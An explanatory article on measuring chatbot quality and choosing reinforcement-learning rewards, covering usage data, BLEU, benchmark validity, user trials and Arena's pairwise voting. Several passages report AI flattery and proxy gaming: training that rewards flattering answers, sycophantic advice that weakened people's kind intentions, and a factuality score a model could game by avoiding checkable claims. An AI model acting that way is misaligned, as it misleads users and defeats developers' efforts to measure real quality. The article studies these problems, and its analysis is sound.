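# Measuring how good a chatbot is, and choosing what to reward when training one

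## What chatbots are used for, and why no simple score exists

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, is probably the most widely used. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending it 18 billion messages a week, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and economists at Duke and Harvard. A year later, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported more than 1 billion users.

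Chatbot developers need to know whether a new version is better than the old one, and users want to know which chatbot to pick. Both want a score, but nobody has found a way to compute one for most of what people ask a chatbot. Developers and the public instead use votes on which of two answers is better, leaderboards built from those votes, and the numbers used to guide training.

### How a chatbot learns to answer

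A user sends a chatbot a message, called the prompt, and the chatbot sends back an answer. The chatbot uses a language model, a mathematical function that takes a string of text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. To write an answer, the program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Because the picks are random, one prompt can lead to many different answers.

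Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and learns grammar, facts and styles in the process. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because many web pages do. The second stage, post-training, trains it to answer. Chatterji and colleagues list the usual methods. Developers can train the model to imitate ideal answers, or use reinforcement learning, with answers graded either by another model or by a function that has access to the correct ones.

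Reinforcement learning shifts a model toward answers with higher reward. Researchers call the model in training the policy and write it π(y | x), the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. A reward signal r(x, y) assigns a number to each answer. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the average reward,

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from D and y drawn from π(· | x),

where D is the prompt distribution, the mix of requests over which developers train or judge the model. In a common version of the procedure, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the training program scores them and compares each score with the average. Say four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the program makes the first answer more likely, makes the last two less likely, and leaves the second roughly alone. Then it repeats this with other prompts, a great many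 times.

The quality of an answer affects training only through r. If r is high for flattering answers, training produces a chatbot that flatters. Chatterji and colleagues describe a chatbot as a model trained to maximize the "quality" of its responses. They put the word in quotation marks themselves, and add only that developers measure this quality "with a variety of metrics".

### A chess game, a program and a letter

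Choosing a reward for a chess program is easy. The rules determine who has won and a computer can apply them, so the program can play itself repeatedly and collect +1 for each win and −1 for each loss, without anyone judging its style. The result of a game is a direct measure, meaning that it measures the quality of interest itself, which is the ability to win at chess.

A model that writes computer code comes close to having a simple score. In *How Do You Measure AI?*, a Communications of the ACM article written when GPT-4o was OpenAI's best model, Columbia University computer scientist Lydia Chilton points out that one can run the code and test whether it did the right thing. Tests cover only the cases their writer thought of, and code that passes them all can still be hard to maintain. But pass or fail is a good measure of whether the program does its job, and a machine can run the tests.

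Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her write to a brother she has not spoken to since their father's funeral. One draft is a four-sentence apology. Another is a page long, with an explanation of why she left early that day and a proposal to visit. There are no tests to run, and a spelling checker would pass both drafts. Which is better depends on what happened at the funeral, what her brother is like, and whether she wants him back in her life or only wants to have written. Most of that information is in neither the prompt nor the drafts.

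Waiting for the outcome is of limited help. Chilton gives the example of a cold email that "looks and sounds like a good cold email should" but may or may not get the response its sender wanted. The letter's outcome arrives weeks later, where the developer cannot see it. If the brother doesn't reply, the letter may have been clumsy, or he may have thrown it away unopened. She can send only one of the drafts, so nobody learns what the other would have done.

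### What people ask for

Requests like the letter appear to be common, so developers can't score only the chess-like ones and ignore the rest. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer ChatGPT accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted the messages by topic so no researcher read them. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information together made up about 77% of use.

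OpenAI has since turned the exercise into a regular data release called Signals, which now samples 1 million messages a month. The table gives shares from the October 26, 2026 release, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* and, for seeking information, by Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). The last row is the remainder. The right-hand column, which is not from OpenAI, roughly sorts the uses by whether anything outside the answer could show it to be right.

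| Topic | Typical requests | July 2024 | September 2026 | What could check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness | 26.1% | 28.1% | little; good advice depends on the person |
| Writing | editing, letters, translation, summaries, fiction | 34.1% | 21.4% | the source text, for translations and summaries |
| Seeking information | facts, products, recipes | 16.7% | 20.2% | a reference work, for facts |
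| Multimedia | making and analyzing images | 2.0% | 8.8% | little, except when the user asks what an image contains |
| Technical help | programming, mathematics, data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% | tests and known results |
| Self-expression, other and unclear | small talk, relationships, role play | 7.6% | 16.9% | almost nothing |

Technical help is the only topic where checking answers is routine, though answers to requests for information can partly be checked too. Chatterji and colleagues separate seeking information from practical guidance because the information should be the same for all users, whereas guidance adapts to the person. In their example, a runner asks for the Boston Marathon qualifying times, which anyone can look up, and then for a training plan, which has to fit her goals and current fitness. If technical help and seeking information both count as checkable, they make up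 24.8% of messages in September 2026, leaving about three-quarters of consumer use with no standard answers to check against.

Some requests for information, such as which product to buy, have no clearly correct answer. Other kinds of request can still be judged partly on correctness. A translation can be plainly wrong, and a tutor's algebra can be checked, although that doesn't show whether the pupil learned anything. Tutoring made up 10.2% of all messages in the 2025 study. About two-thirds of the writing messages ask ChatGPT to change or condense text that the user supplies. That often makes the standard more personal, since a good edit of someone's letter is one that she recognizes as what she meant.

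A more serious limitation is that OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage. It leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that it probably understates technical use. Chatterji and colleagues suspect that the fall in technical help since 2024 reflects programmers moving to other tools, and they cite a count for Claude, Anthropic's rival chatbot, in which programming made up 33% of work-related conversations. A quarter is a fair guess at the checkable share for a general-purpose chatbot, but the share across all uses of language models must be higher.

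The shares also depend on the sample. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) sorted 37,845 Australian conversations from April 2023 to July 2025 into the same topics. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection whose makers offered free chatbot access to people who agreed to have their conversations recorded. Writing made up 33.2% and practical guidance only 14.7%. Ma, Gero and colleagues caution that WildChat does not represent all use, so these shares may reflect who wants free access more than how Australians use chatbots. SparkToro, a research firm, sorted the 2026 conversations of an American opt-in panel into its own categories and found that images and design ranked first, at 17.6%, according to Search Engine Journal's *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel*. Even OpenAI's two series disagree. For mid-2025, the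 study put seeking information at 24% and Signals puts it at 18.3%, although both used the same classifier instructions. There is no published explanation for the difference.

Which of two chatbots is better "overall" can depend on the mix of requests. Suppose model A gives a good answer to 80% of writing requests and 60% of requests for guidance, model B to 60% and 80%, and the two are equal at everything else. B would then give good answers 1.3 percentage points more often than A on the Signals mix of September 2026, but A would lead by 3.7 points on the Australian logs.

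The mix of uses also changes over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorted messages into 53 capabilities and found that people had tried twice as many of them six months after signing up as in their first weeks. Work use is also becoming more varied. Across 74 countries, the ten most common work activities fell from an average of 56.0% of classified work messages in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. All these figures count requests. *Ce que les Français demandent vraiment à ChatGPT au travail* (2026), from the French technology site Clubic, points out that a message asking ChatGPT to correct a document does not prove that the correction succeeded.

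### Counting shared words

Researchers had met the problem long before ChatGPT, in machine translation. Their solution was to have a person write a reference answer and let a computer count how much of the machine's wording matched it. The best-known such metric is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues at IBM published in 2002. It takes the fraction of the machine's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four fractions p₁ to p₄:

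BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

The penalty BP lowers the score when the machine's text is shorter than the reference. The score works tolerably well for translation, at least for comparing whole systems over many sentences, because good translations of the same sentence tend to share words.

Two good letters to a brother can have few words in common. If the reference is "I am sorry that I missed your wedding", the sentence "I am glad that I missed your wedding" matches it in 7 of 8 words, 5 of 7 word pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 2 of 5 runs of four, so its BLEU score is 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Forgive me for not being there on the day" shares no words with the reference and scores 0.

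Liu, Lowe and colleagues tested such metrics on conversation in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016). They had people rate replies that dialogue programs had produced for Twitter exchanges and for technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Then they compared the ratings with BLEU, with related word-overlap scores, and with metrics that compare the meanings of words instead of their spelling. The correlation with human ratings was very weak on Twitter, and there was none on the Ubuntu chats. The metrics failed mainly because a remark in conversation has many good replies and the reference contains only one, not because the programs of 2016 were crude by present standards. The problem gets worse as answers get longer and more personal.

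The reference itself can also be bad. XSum is a standard collection of news articles with short summaries. Kathleen McKeown, who works on language processing at Columbia, told Communications of the ACM that some of its reference summaries are unfaithful to the articles. ROUGE, which scores summaries by word overlap, will then reward a model for being unfaithful in the same way.

### From measurement to reward

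The difficulty of scoring answers leads to a conclusion about training in five steps.

1. Quality across general use cannot be computed from an answer. Where a test or a reference work exists, a program can settle part of the matter, and developers can reward the checkable result. For the letter there is nothing to compare the answer with. A language model can grade it, but the grade is one more opinion.

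2. What developers can collect is judgments. Visitors to Arena, a public voting site, choose between two answers; experts and other models can give marks. Records of what users do afterwards, such as whether they come back, are the likeliest exception, if they reveal something that no one's opinion does.

3. Pooled judgments rank models coarsely, and in few domains, a domain being a kind of use such as tax questions or poetry. This is an empirical claim, and it could turn out false with enough votes of the right kind.

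4. Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer. A ranking of models, however exact, does not supply one. That model A usually beats model B is no help in scoring the particular letter that the policy wrote a moment ago.

5. So that number is a proxy, something measurable that takes the place of quality and can come apart from it, and somebody must choose it. For code the choice may be nearly forced, because tests lie close to what the user wants. For the letter, a developer has to decide whose judgment to imitate, and on which prompts.

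## What "quality" means for a general-purpose chatbot

Calling a reward a proxy assumes that there is some quality for it to stand in for. The natural definition of that quality is an average. A chatbot is as good as its answers are valuable to the people who ask for them, averaged over those people and their prompts:

Q(π) = E[ v(u, x, y) ], with (u, x) drawn from D and y drawn from π(· | x).

Here u is a user, x is the prompt that user sends, y is the answer, and v(u, x, y) is how much good the answer does that user. D is again the prompt distribution, except that each prompt now comes with its sender. The formula resembles the training objective J(π), but the reward r(x, y) in J(π) does not depend on the user, so it can at best match the average of v over everyone who sends x.

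Nobody knows D, v, or the right time to observe v. Usage logs give one version of D, in which a person who sends 200 messages a week counts 200 times as much as someone who sends one. One could also weight people equally, or weight prompts by what is at stake, so that a question about chest pain counts more than many requests for recipes. The value v has no natural unit, so somebody has to decide how many good recipes make up for one missed heart attack. It can also change between when the user reads the answer and six months later.

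The definition leaves out everyone but the user. A persuasive scam email has high value to the scammer, so the definition also needs a term for harm to other people, or a limit on that harm that no benefit to the user can override.

### What goes into value

Suppose a man with a sore knee asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood pressure tablets. An answer is correct if its claims are true, such as that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that lower it. It is useful only if he then knows what to take tonight. It is honest if it sounds as confident as the model's evidence justifies, so a lucky guess presented as settled fact is correct but not honest. An answer like "I'm not sure, ask a pharmacist" can be honest without being much help. Safety depends on what happens if he follows the advice, and the same advice is more dangerous if he has kidney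 disease. Any long-term benefit would show up in his knee and his blood pressure months later.

Tone is also part of quality, and readers notice it first. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, 14 of them on GPT-4 or its predecessors, and found that chatbots' replies to patients generally came across as more empathic than human professionals'. It also warns that inaccurate advice could outweigh any gain in empathy. Patients can feel a reply's warmth at once but may need medical training to spot a mistake in it, which is one reason to be careful with users' votes.

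### Two people, one prompt

Suppose two people ask for a meal plan of 1,200 calories a day. One was told by a doctor to lose weight and needs the plan, while the other is recovering from anorexia and needs someone to talk her out of it. The table gives invented values for three possible answers, and each answer's average if 1 in 20 or 1 in 100 of the people who send this prompt have an eating disorder.

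| Answer | Value to the dieter | Value to the person with anorexia | Average at 1 in 20 | Average at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meal plan | 10 | −50 | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| "Please see a doctor" | 2 | 5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| A question about health, then a suitable answer | 8 | 5 | 7.9 | 8.0 |

The best answer under this definition depends on who is asking. If the percentage is above about 3.5%, the chatbot should ask first, and below that it should write the plan. Nobody knows the percentage for this prompt, and the −50 is a moral judgment. Someone who thinks that convenience for 99 people can't justify serious harm to the hundredth will reject averaging and want a limit on how bad the worst case can be.

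In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much the safety of a chatbot's answer depends on the user. They put health and finance questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Healthcare and finance professionals invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. An LLM judge, a language model that grades answers in place of a person, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, with and without a client's profile. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). The same answers scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients and 5 or 6 for the least vulnerable.

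This gap did not fully close when up to five facts about the client's circumstances were added to each prompt, even when professionals had chosen which facts mattered most. The researchers did not formally check the judge against human ratings, and they advise caution about the exact size of the gaps. The direction of the gaps is easier to believe because it was the same for all three models and both subjects.

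### An answer that pleases today

A chatbot might tell the woman writing to her brother that she was right to leave the funeral early and that he is the one who should apologize. She may like that reply very much that day, but if she then never sends the letter, the reply will have done her more harm than good a year later.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a chatbot can please people without helping them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long randomized study in which some people talked to a chatbot that researchers had steered toward seeking a relationship with them. Conversations with it lifted mood by about 2.5 percentage points more than conversations with a version that avoided relationships. The lift shrank with repetition, and the participants' psychosocial health did not improve. These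 results do not show that the chatbot harmed them.

Flattery may do worse. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice, which takes the user's side to please them, reduced people's intentions to act kindly toward others. Weaker intentions fall well short of a family breakup, but the same paper cites Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after only 20 minutes of conversation. Measuring v at the end of a conversation would miss any later effects, but rewarding later outcomes instead has its own difficulties.

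### Whether a test measures what its name promises

Since nobody can observe v directly, researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark can lack what psychologists have long called construct validity, the degree to which a test's scores are evidence about the thing it claims to measure. For example, a vocabulary quiz presented as an intelligence test may have little construct validity.

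*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, using 29 expert reviewers. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

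Two of the findings affect how well the benchmarks measure Q. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, so the benchmarks' questions are a poor sample of D. And 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. That works better for arithmetic than for writing letters. Only 13.0% used any human ratings.

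GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems, is one of the better benchmarks. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid for grade-school math. But the score also depends on reading comprehension, and models do noticeably worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the originals were in their training data. A high score is good evidence that a model can do those word problems, but much weaker evidence that it can reason.

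Even the format of a test can affect the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies in cases written by clinicians. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeats the test and argues that part of the failure comes from making the model pick from multiple-choice options. It also criticizes the cases. Real patients leave things out and get things wrong, but a chatbot can ask them questions.

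### Good alone, worse with people

A randomized trial led by the University of Oxford tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R, all from 2024. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, according to the Reuters report in Newsmax's *Study* (2026).

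The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in Britain to work through the scenarios. Some used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. People with a chatbot identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* reports that the control group was "76% more likely" to identify the condition, but that may be a ratio of odds, in which case the difference in percentage points would be much smaller than it sounds.

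University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three reasons for the drop. Users did not know what to tell the chatbot, its answers varied with small changes in wording, and it mixed good and bad advice that users couldn't tell apart. Two participants described the same stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added "worst headache ever", and the chatbot sent him to the hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot told him to lie down in a dark room.

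CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, reprinted from The New York Times, attributes about half of the mistakes to users, who left out important symptoms. Andrew Bean, who led both this trial and the review of benchmarks, told the Times that a chatbot should perhaps know what to ask, as a doctor does. His point fits the definition of Q, which averages over actual users, including those who leave things out. OpenAI replied that it had since retired the model in the trial and that, by its own figures, its current models are much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up.

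The gap also appears outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people answer 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, in conversation with one of two models. Across 7,336 conversations, the model's accuracy when working alone did not predict the accuracy of person and model together, and the two differed significantly in math, physics and moral reasoning.

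Benchmark scores can also change without any person in the conversation. Testers usually send questions through an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs query a model directly. The public uses a website or app, where the company adds hidden instructions and settings. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford audit, sent the same questions both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. It used nine benchmarks and ran every question five times, submitting both copies within seconds of each other.

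All seven systems were less accurate through the chat interface than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The loss ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, about the same as the gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. The rankings also changed. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but trailed it by 88.3% to 89.0% through the chat interface. Across benchmarks, the correlation between the two rankings averaged only 0.52, where 1 means the same order.

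Copies of the hidden instructions circulate online, and adding them to the API prompts hardly changed the accuracy gap. The companies don't reveal which model answers in the chat window, so some of the gap may come from using different models. The auditors also switched off web search and memory where they could, which made the comparison fairer but the chatbots less like the ones people use. With search on, the app might well beat the API on factual questions. For anyone choosing a chatbot, this means a lead of two or three points on an API benchmark may not hold in the app.

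### What a trial with users costs

A randomized trial comes closest to measuring Q directly. Researchers randomly assign people to chatbot A, chatbot B or no chatbot, and compare how they fare. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large enough difference can be attributed to the chatbots. The results also reflect how people use chatbots, including when they write vague prompts or only half read the answers. In the Oxford trial, however, participants responded to made-up illnesses, and researchers scored their decisions against doctors' answers, so the trial did not show whether anyone's health would have improved.

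Small improvements need large trials. Suppose 44% of people choose the right action with the old model and 47% with the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed for each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.44 × 0.56 + 0.47 × 0.53) / 0.03² ≈ 4,300.

That makes 8,600 people, more than six times the Oxford total, to compare two versions in one domain.

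Chatbots are also awkward to test this way. Participants know whether they have one, and no placebo exists, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes of its own experiment. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through that experiment's data collection, and the researchers let participants use it, so the models being tested changed during the study. People in a control group can still use a chatbot at home or come across one in a search engine, a problem that *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) raises in its advice on reporting such studies.

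Trials are also slow. For *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif searched 11,628 medical publications on language models from January 2023 to June 2026 and found 84 randomized trials. Where the model could be identified, the median trial had tested one released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints. They attribute most of this lag to the choice of model. About 62% of the trials tested a family that its developer had stopped updating, and trials of current families were no further behind than other studies, though there were only 22 of them. Choosing newer models would help, but a trial takes one to two years, and they estimate that a new family arrives every six to nine months.

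A developer with millions of users can run randomized trials much faster, but usually sees only ratings and return visits, which are also proxies for how the chatbot affects users. No trial could score every answer in reinforcement learning. At most, a trial could occasionally check whether a measure that is easier to collect still matches what happens to users.

### The case for one general ability

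The strongest objection to all this is that one underlying ability may govern how well a model does at everything. Developers could then measure that ability on math and code, where scoring is easy, and expect the model's letters to improve as well.

There is good evidence for something like a general capability in language models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into a single index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3, used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that best accounts for the differences between models. That sum captured about half of the variance, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* reports that the general factor behind intelligence tests in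 people accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive.

The objection is right when the choice is between a model from 2023 and one from 2026, because the newer one is better at nearly everything, probably including letters. But developers and users mostly choose between models of about the same age, where the general factor helps much less. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures, because models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part and an independent part specific to the benchmark. A correlation of 0.73 then means the general part has 2.7 times the variance of the specific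 part (0.73/0.27). If models of the same age differ only a third as much in general ability, the variance of the general part falls to a ninth, or 0.3 times that of the specific part, and the correlation drops to 0.23 (0.3/1.3).

It isn't clear what the factor is, either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that good tests of one ability should correlate more with each other than with tests of other abilities. Epoch AI's benchmarks correlate at 0.79 within a category such as math or coding and only slightly less, at 0.68, across categories. Either the abilities are nearly the same (Epoch AI's "deep" explanation), or developers improve them all at once because customers want them all (the "contingent" explanation). Epoch AI leans slightly toward the second. Its evidence is a weaker second component, on which Claude models score high because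 they are good at tasks that involve operating a computer and worse at vision and advanced math. Other studies have found one factor or three, and the *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to changing sets of models and to benchmarks that cover too little.

The half of the variance that the factor doesn't explain may matter a great deal to someone with a particular use. Epoch AI cautions that a specialized model can be very capable in its field and still get a low index score. More importantly, the factor can only summarize what the benchmarks measure. The twelve with the most weight test things like science questions, programming, math and games, all of which a program can score. The factor leaves out tone, flattery and what happens to the user six months later. A chatbot with a higher score may well be able to write both of the woman's letters better, but neither she nor the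 developer can learn from the score which one she should send.

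## What a vote between two answers records

The woman writing to her brother can still read both letters herself and pick one. Arena, a voting site that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, collects choices like hers. The company that runs the site, also called Arena, reports that by June 2026 it had more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes on text, images and video (Arena, 2026).

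### From prompt to vote

A visitor to Arena writes a prompt on any subject. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". She can continue the conversation with both before she votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after she votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes these steps as they worked in 2023 and 2024. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each chatbot one score based on its wins and losses.

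The visitor wrote the prompt herself, so she knows what she wanted, while a hired rater would have to guess. Hiding the names keeps her from voting for a favorite company, and she can't choose which models to compare.

Her click records which answer seemed better right after she read both, before she could know whether her brother would reply. The click doesn't show how much better the answer seemed, or why. Voters often choose no winner. Of the 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% rejected both answers.

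### Why comparing is easier than grading

Arena could instead ask visitors to grade each answer from 1 to 10. But some people are stricter than others, so a grade would be something like q + b, where q is how good the answer seems and b is how lenient the voter is. A strict voter might give the two letters 4 and 6, and a lenient one 7 and 9. Their grades look very different, yet both prefer the second letter by two points, because b cancels:

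(q₂ + b) − (q₁ + b) = q₂ − q₁.

A voter comparing two answers also doesn't have to remember what a score of 7 means. Chen and colleagues draw on psychological research, dating to 1927, on why comparisons are more consistent than grades. People tend to judge a single item against whatever they have seen recently, so their grades shift with experience. Showing two answers together gives the voter a fixed point of comparison. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of an online labor market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality.

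The same cancellation discards something a developer may want to know. Two terrible letters produce a winner as easily as two excellent ones. The "both are bad" button recovers part of this. In Chen and colleagues' model of a vote, the voter has a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable, and she rejects both answers when

max(q_A, q_B) < r.

Otherwise, she picks the answer with the higher q if she has a preference. Arena's four buttons therefore combine a comparison of the two answers with a test of whether either is good enough.

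### Length, tone and facts

The q in this model is how good an answer seems, and length and formatting can affect it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, three of Arena's researchers, proposed a correction called style control in *Does Style Matter?* (2024). They added the differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages to the formula that predicts votes. In simplified form, it is

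log( P(A wins) / P(B wins) ) = s_A − s_B + β₁ × (difference in length) + β₂ × (difference in formatting),

where s_A and s_B are the models' scores. The fit estimates the β's from all the votes together, and they capture how strongly style goes with winning. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, which makes the left side 0.41. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53% for answers of equal length.

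Length mattered far more than formatting. Adding both to the formula lowered two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, in the 2024 ranking and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

However, the formula doesn't distinguish padding from thoroughness, so if longer answers also cover more of what users need, style control subtracts some real quality. In its 2026 post on factuality, Arena argues that rewarding style is not wrong in itself, because presentation is part of communicating well. Arena is more concerned that a polished answer may hide a mistake.

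Arena uses the same technique to adjust for other biases. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its chats with a single model into contests between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two biases in the resulting votes. People favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

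Factual mistakes are harder to correct for, because someone has to find them first. A visitor who asks about an unfamiliar subject can rarely spot an error without looking it up, and a confident tone makes errors even harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models answer more or less assertively and found that raters perceived fewer factual errors when the tone was more assertive.

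In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that takes factual accuracy into account. A program extracts the checkable claims from a sample of answers, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins a second contest. By default, this contest counts for 25% of the combined score and people's votes count for 75%.

The agents have checked over 2 million claims. In ordinary text chats, about 87% of the checked claims were true, and answers averaged five claims each. If errors were independent, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50).

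Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how much voters like a model and how factual it is. Most of the models voters like best lose points as factuality is given more weight. Claude and Gemini models mostly fall or stay level, while GPT and Grok models rise or stay level. The factuality score is still a proxy, because AI systems do the checking. Used alone, it would also reward a model for avoiding checkable claims, since an answer without any can win or tie a factuality comparison but can't lose one.

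### How often people agree

In the 2024 paper *Chatbot Arena*, the site's founders compared visitors' votes with those of experts, graduate students told to fact-check the answers. The experts agreed with the visitors in 72% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. The contests were between GPT-4 Turbo and much weaker models, so agreement would probably be lower for closely matched models.

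Agreement between judges can be much lower on open-ended questions. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, asked four computer science students to compare answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had guidelines and unlimited time, and they judged thesis, organization, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style separately. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It never exceeded about 0.20 even when they compared answers from GPT-4o with answers from the much older GPT-3.5.

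Four students are a tiny sample, and the researchers chose these questions because they were subjective. Careful voters can disagree because one wants a plan for schools and another wants a survey of opinions. Zhao and colleagues argue that such votes are useful, because an even split suggests that the two models do about equally well on that kind of prompt. But a split among careful voters looks the same as one among people who clicked at random.

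Many visitors come to Arena for free access to chatbots, and nobody pays them to vote carefully. Zhao and colleagues replaced some of 55,000 published Arena votes with random ones and tracked the ranks of three models from 2023. With 10% random votes, one model rose five places, another fell five, and the third stayed where it was. When 10% of the votes were instead changed to favor one of the three, that model rose at least four places, whichever it was. Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless. In October 2024, the researchers got 100 automated votes past Arena's defenses, making them all ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

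Collecting more votes helps correct for careless voting. Random votes pull every win rate toward 50%, so if 10% of votes are random, a true win rate of 66.7% becomes 65.0%. But random votes don't favor any model, so their effect on the ranking fades as votes accumulate. Dishonest votes all push the ranking the same way, so collecting more votes helps only if it reduces the share that are dishonest.

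### Unchanged models, harsher voters

Chen and colleagues used Arena's public log to test whether voters' standards change. They kept only contests between models that had not changed, either because the company had published a dated version or because anyone could download the final model. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, from May 2023 to August 2024. They compared votes on each pair with earlier votes on the same pair, so the arrival of better models could not directly affect the result.

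The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. In 2024, which has 92% of the votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month. The share went up for all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

People's choices between the two answers were much steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won 66.7%. From January to August 2024, its share changed by 0.00 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points for the change over the whole period. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same months. The evidence of steadiness is limited to 2024. In the early months of 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of models, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points. It later recovered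 about half of that.

The researchers tested whether the increase in rejections came from harder prompts, hidden changes to the models, a redesigned web page or a different crowd.

| Possible cause | Votes used for the test | Rise in "both are bad" per month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 points |
| Hidden changes to the models | models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 points |
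| Changes to Arena's page | votes between one change to the page and the next | 1.03 points |
| A different crowd | the same voter at different times | 1.90 points |

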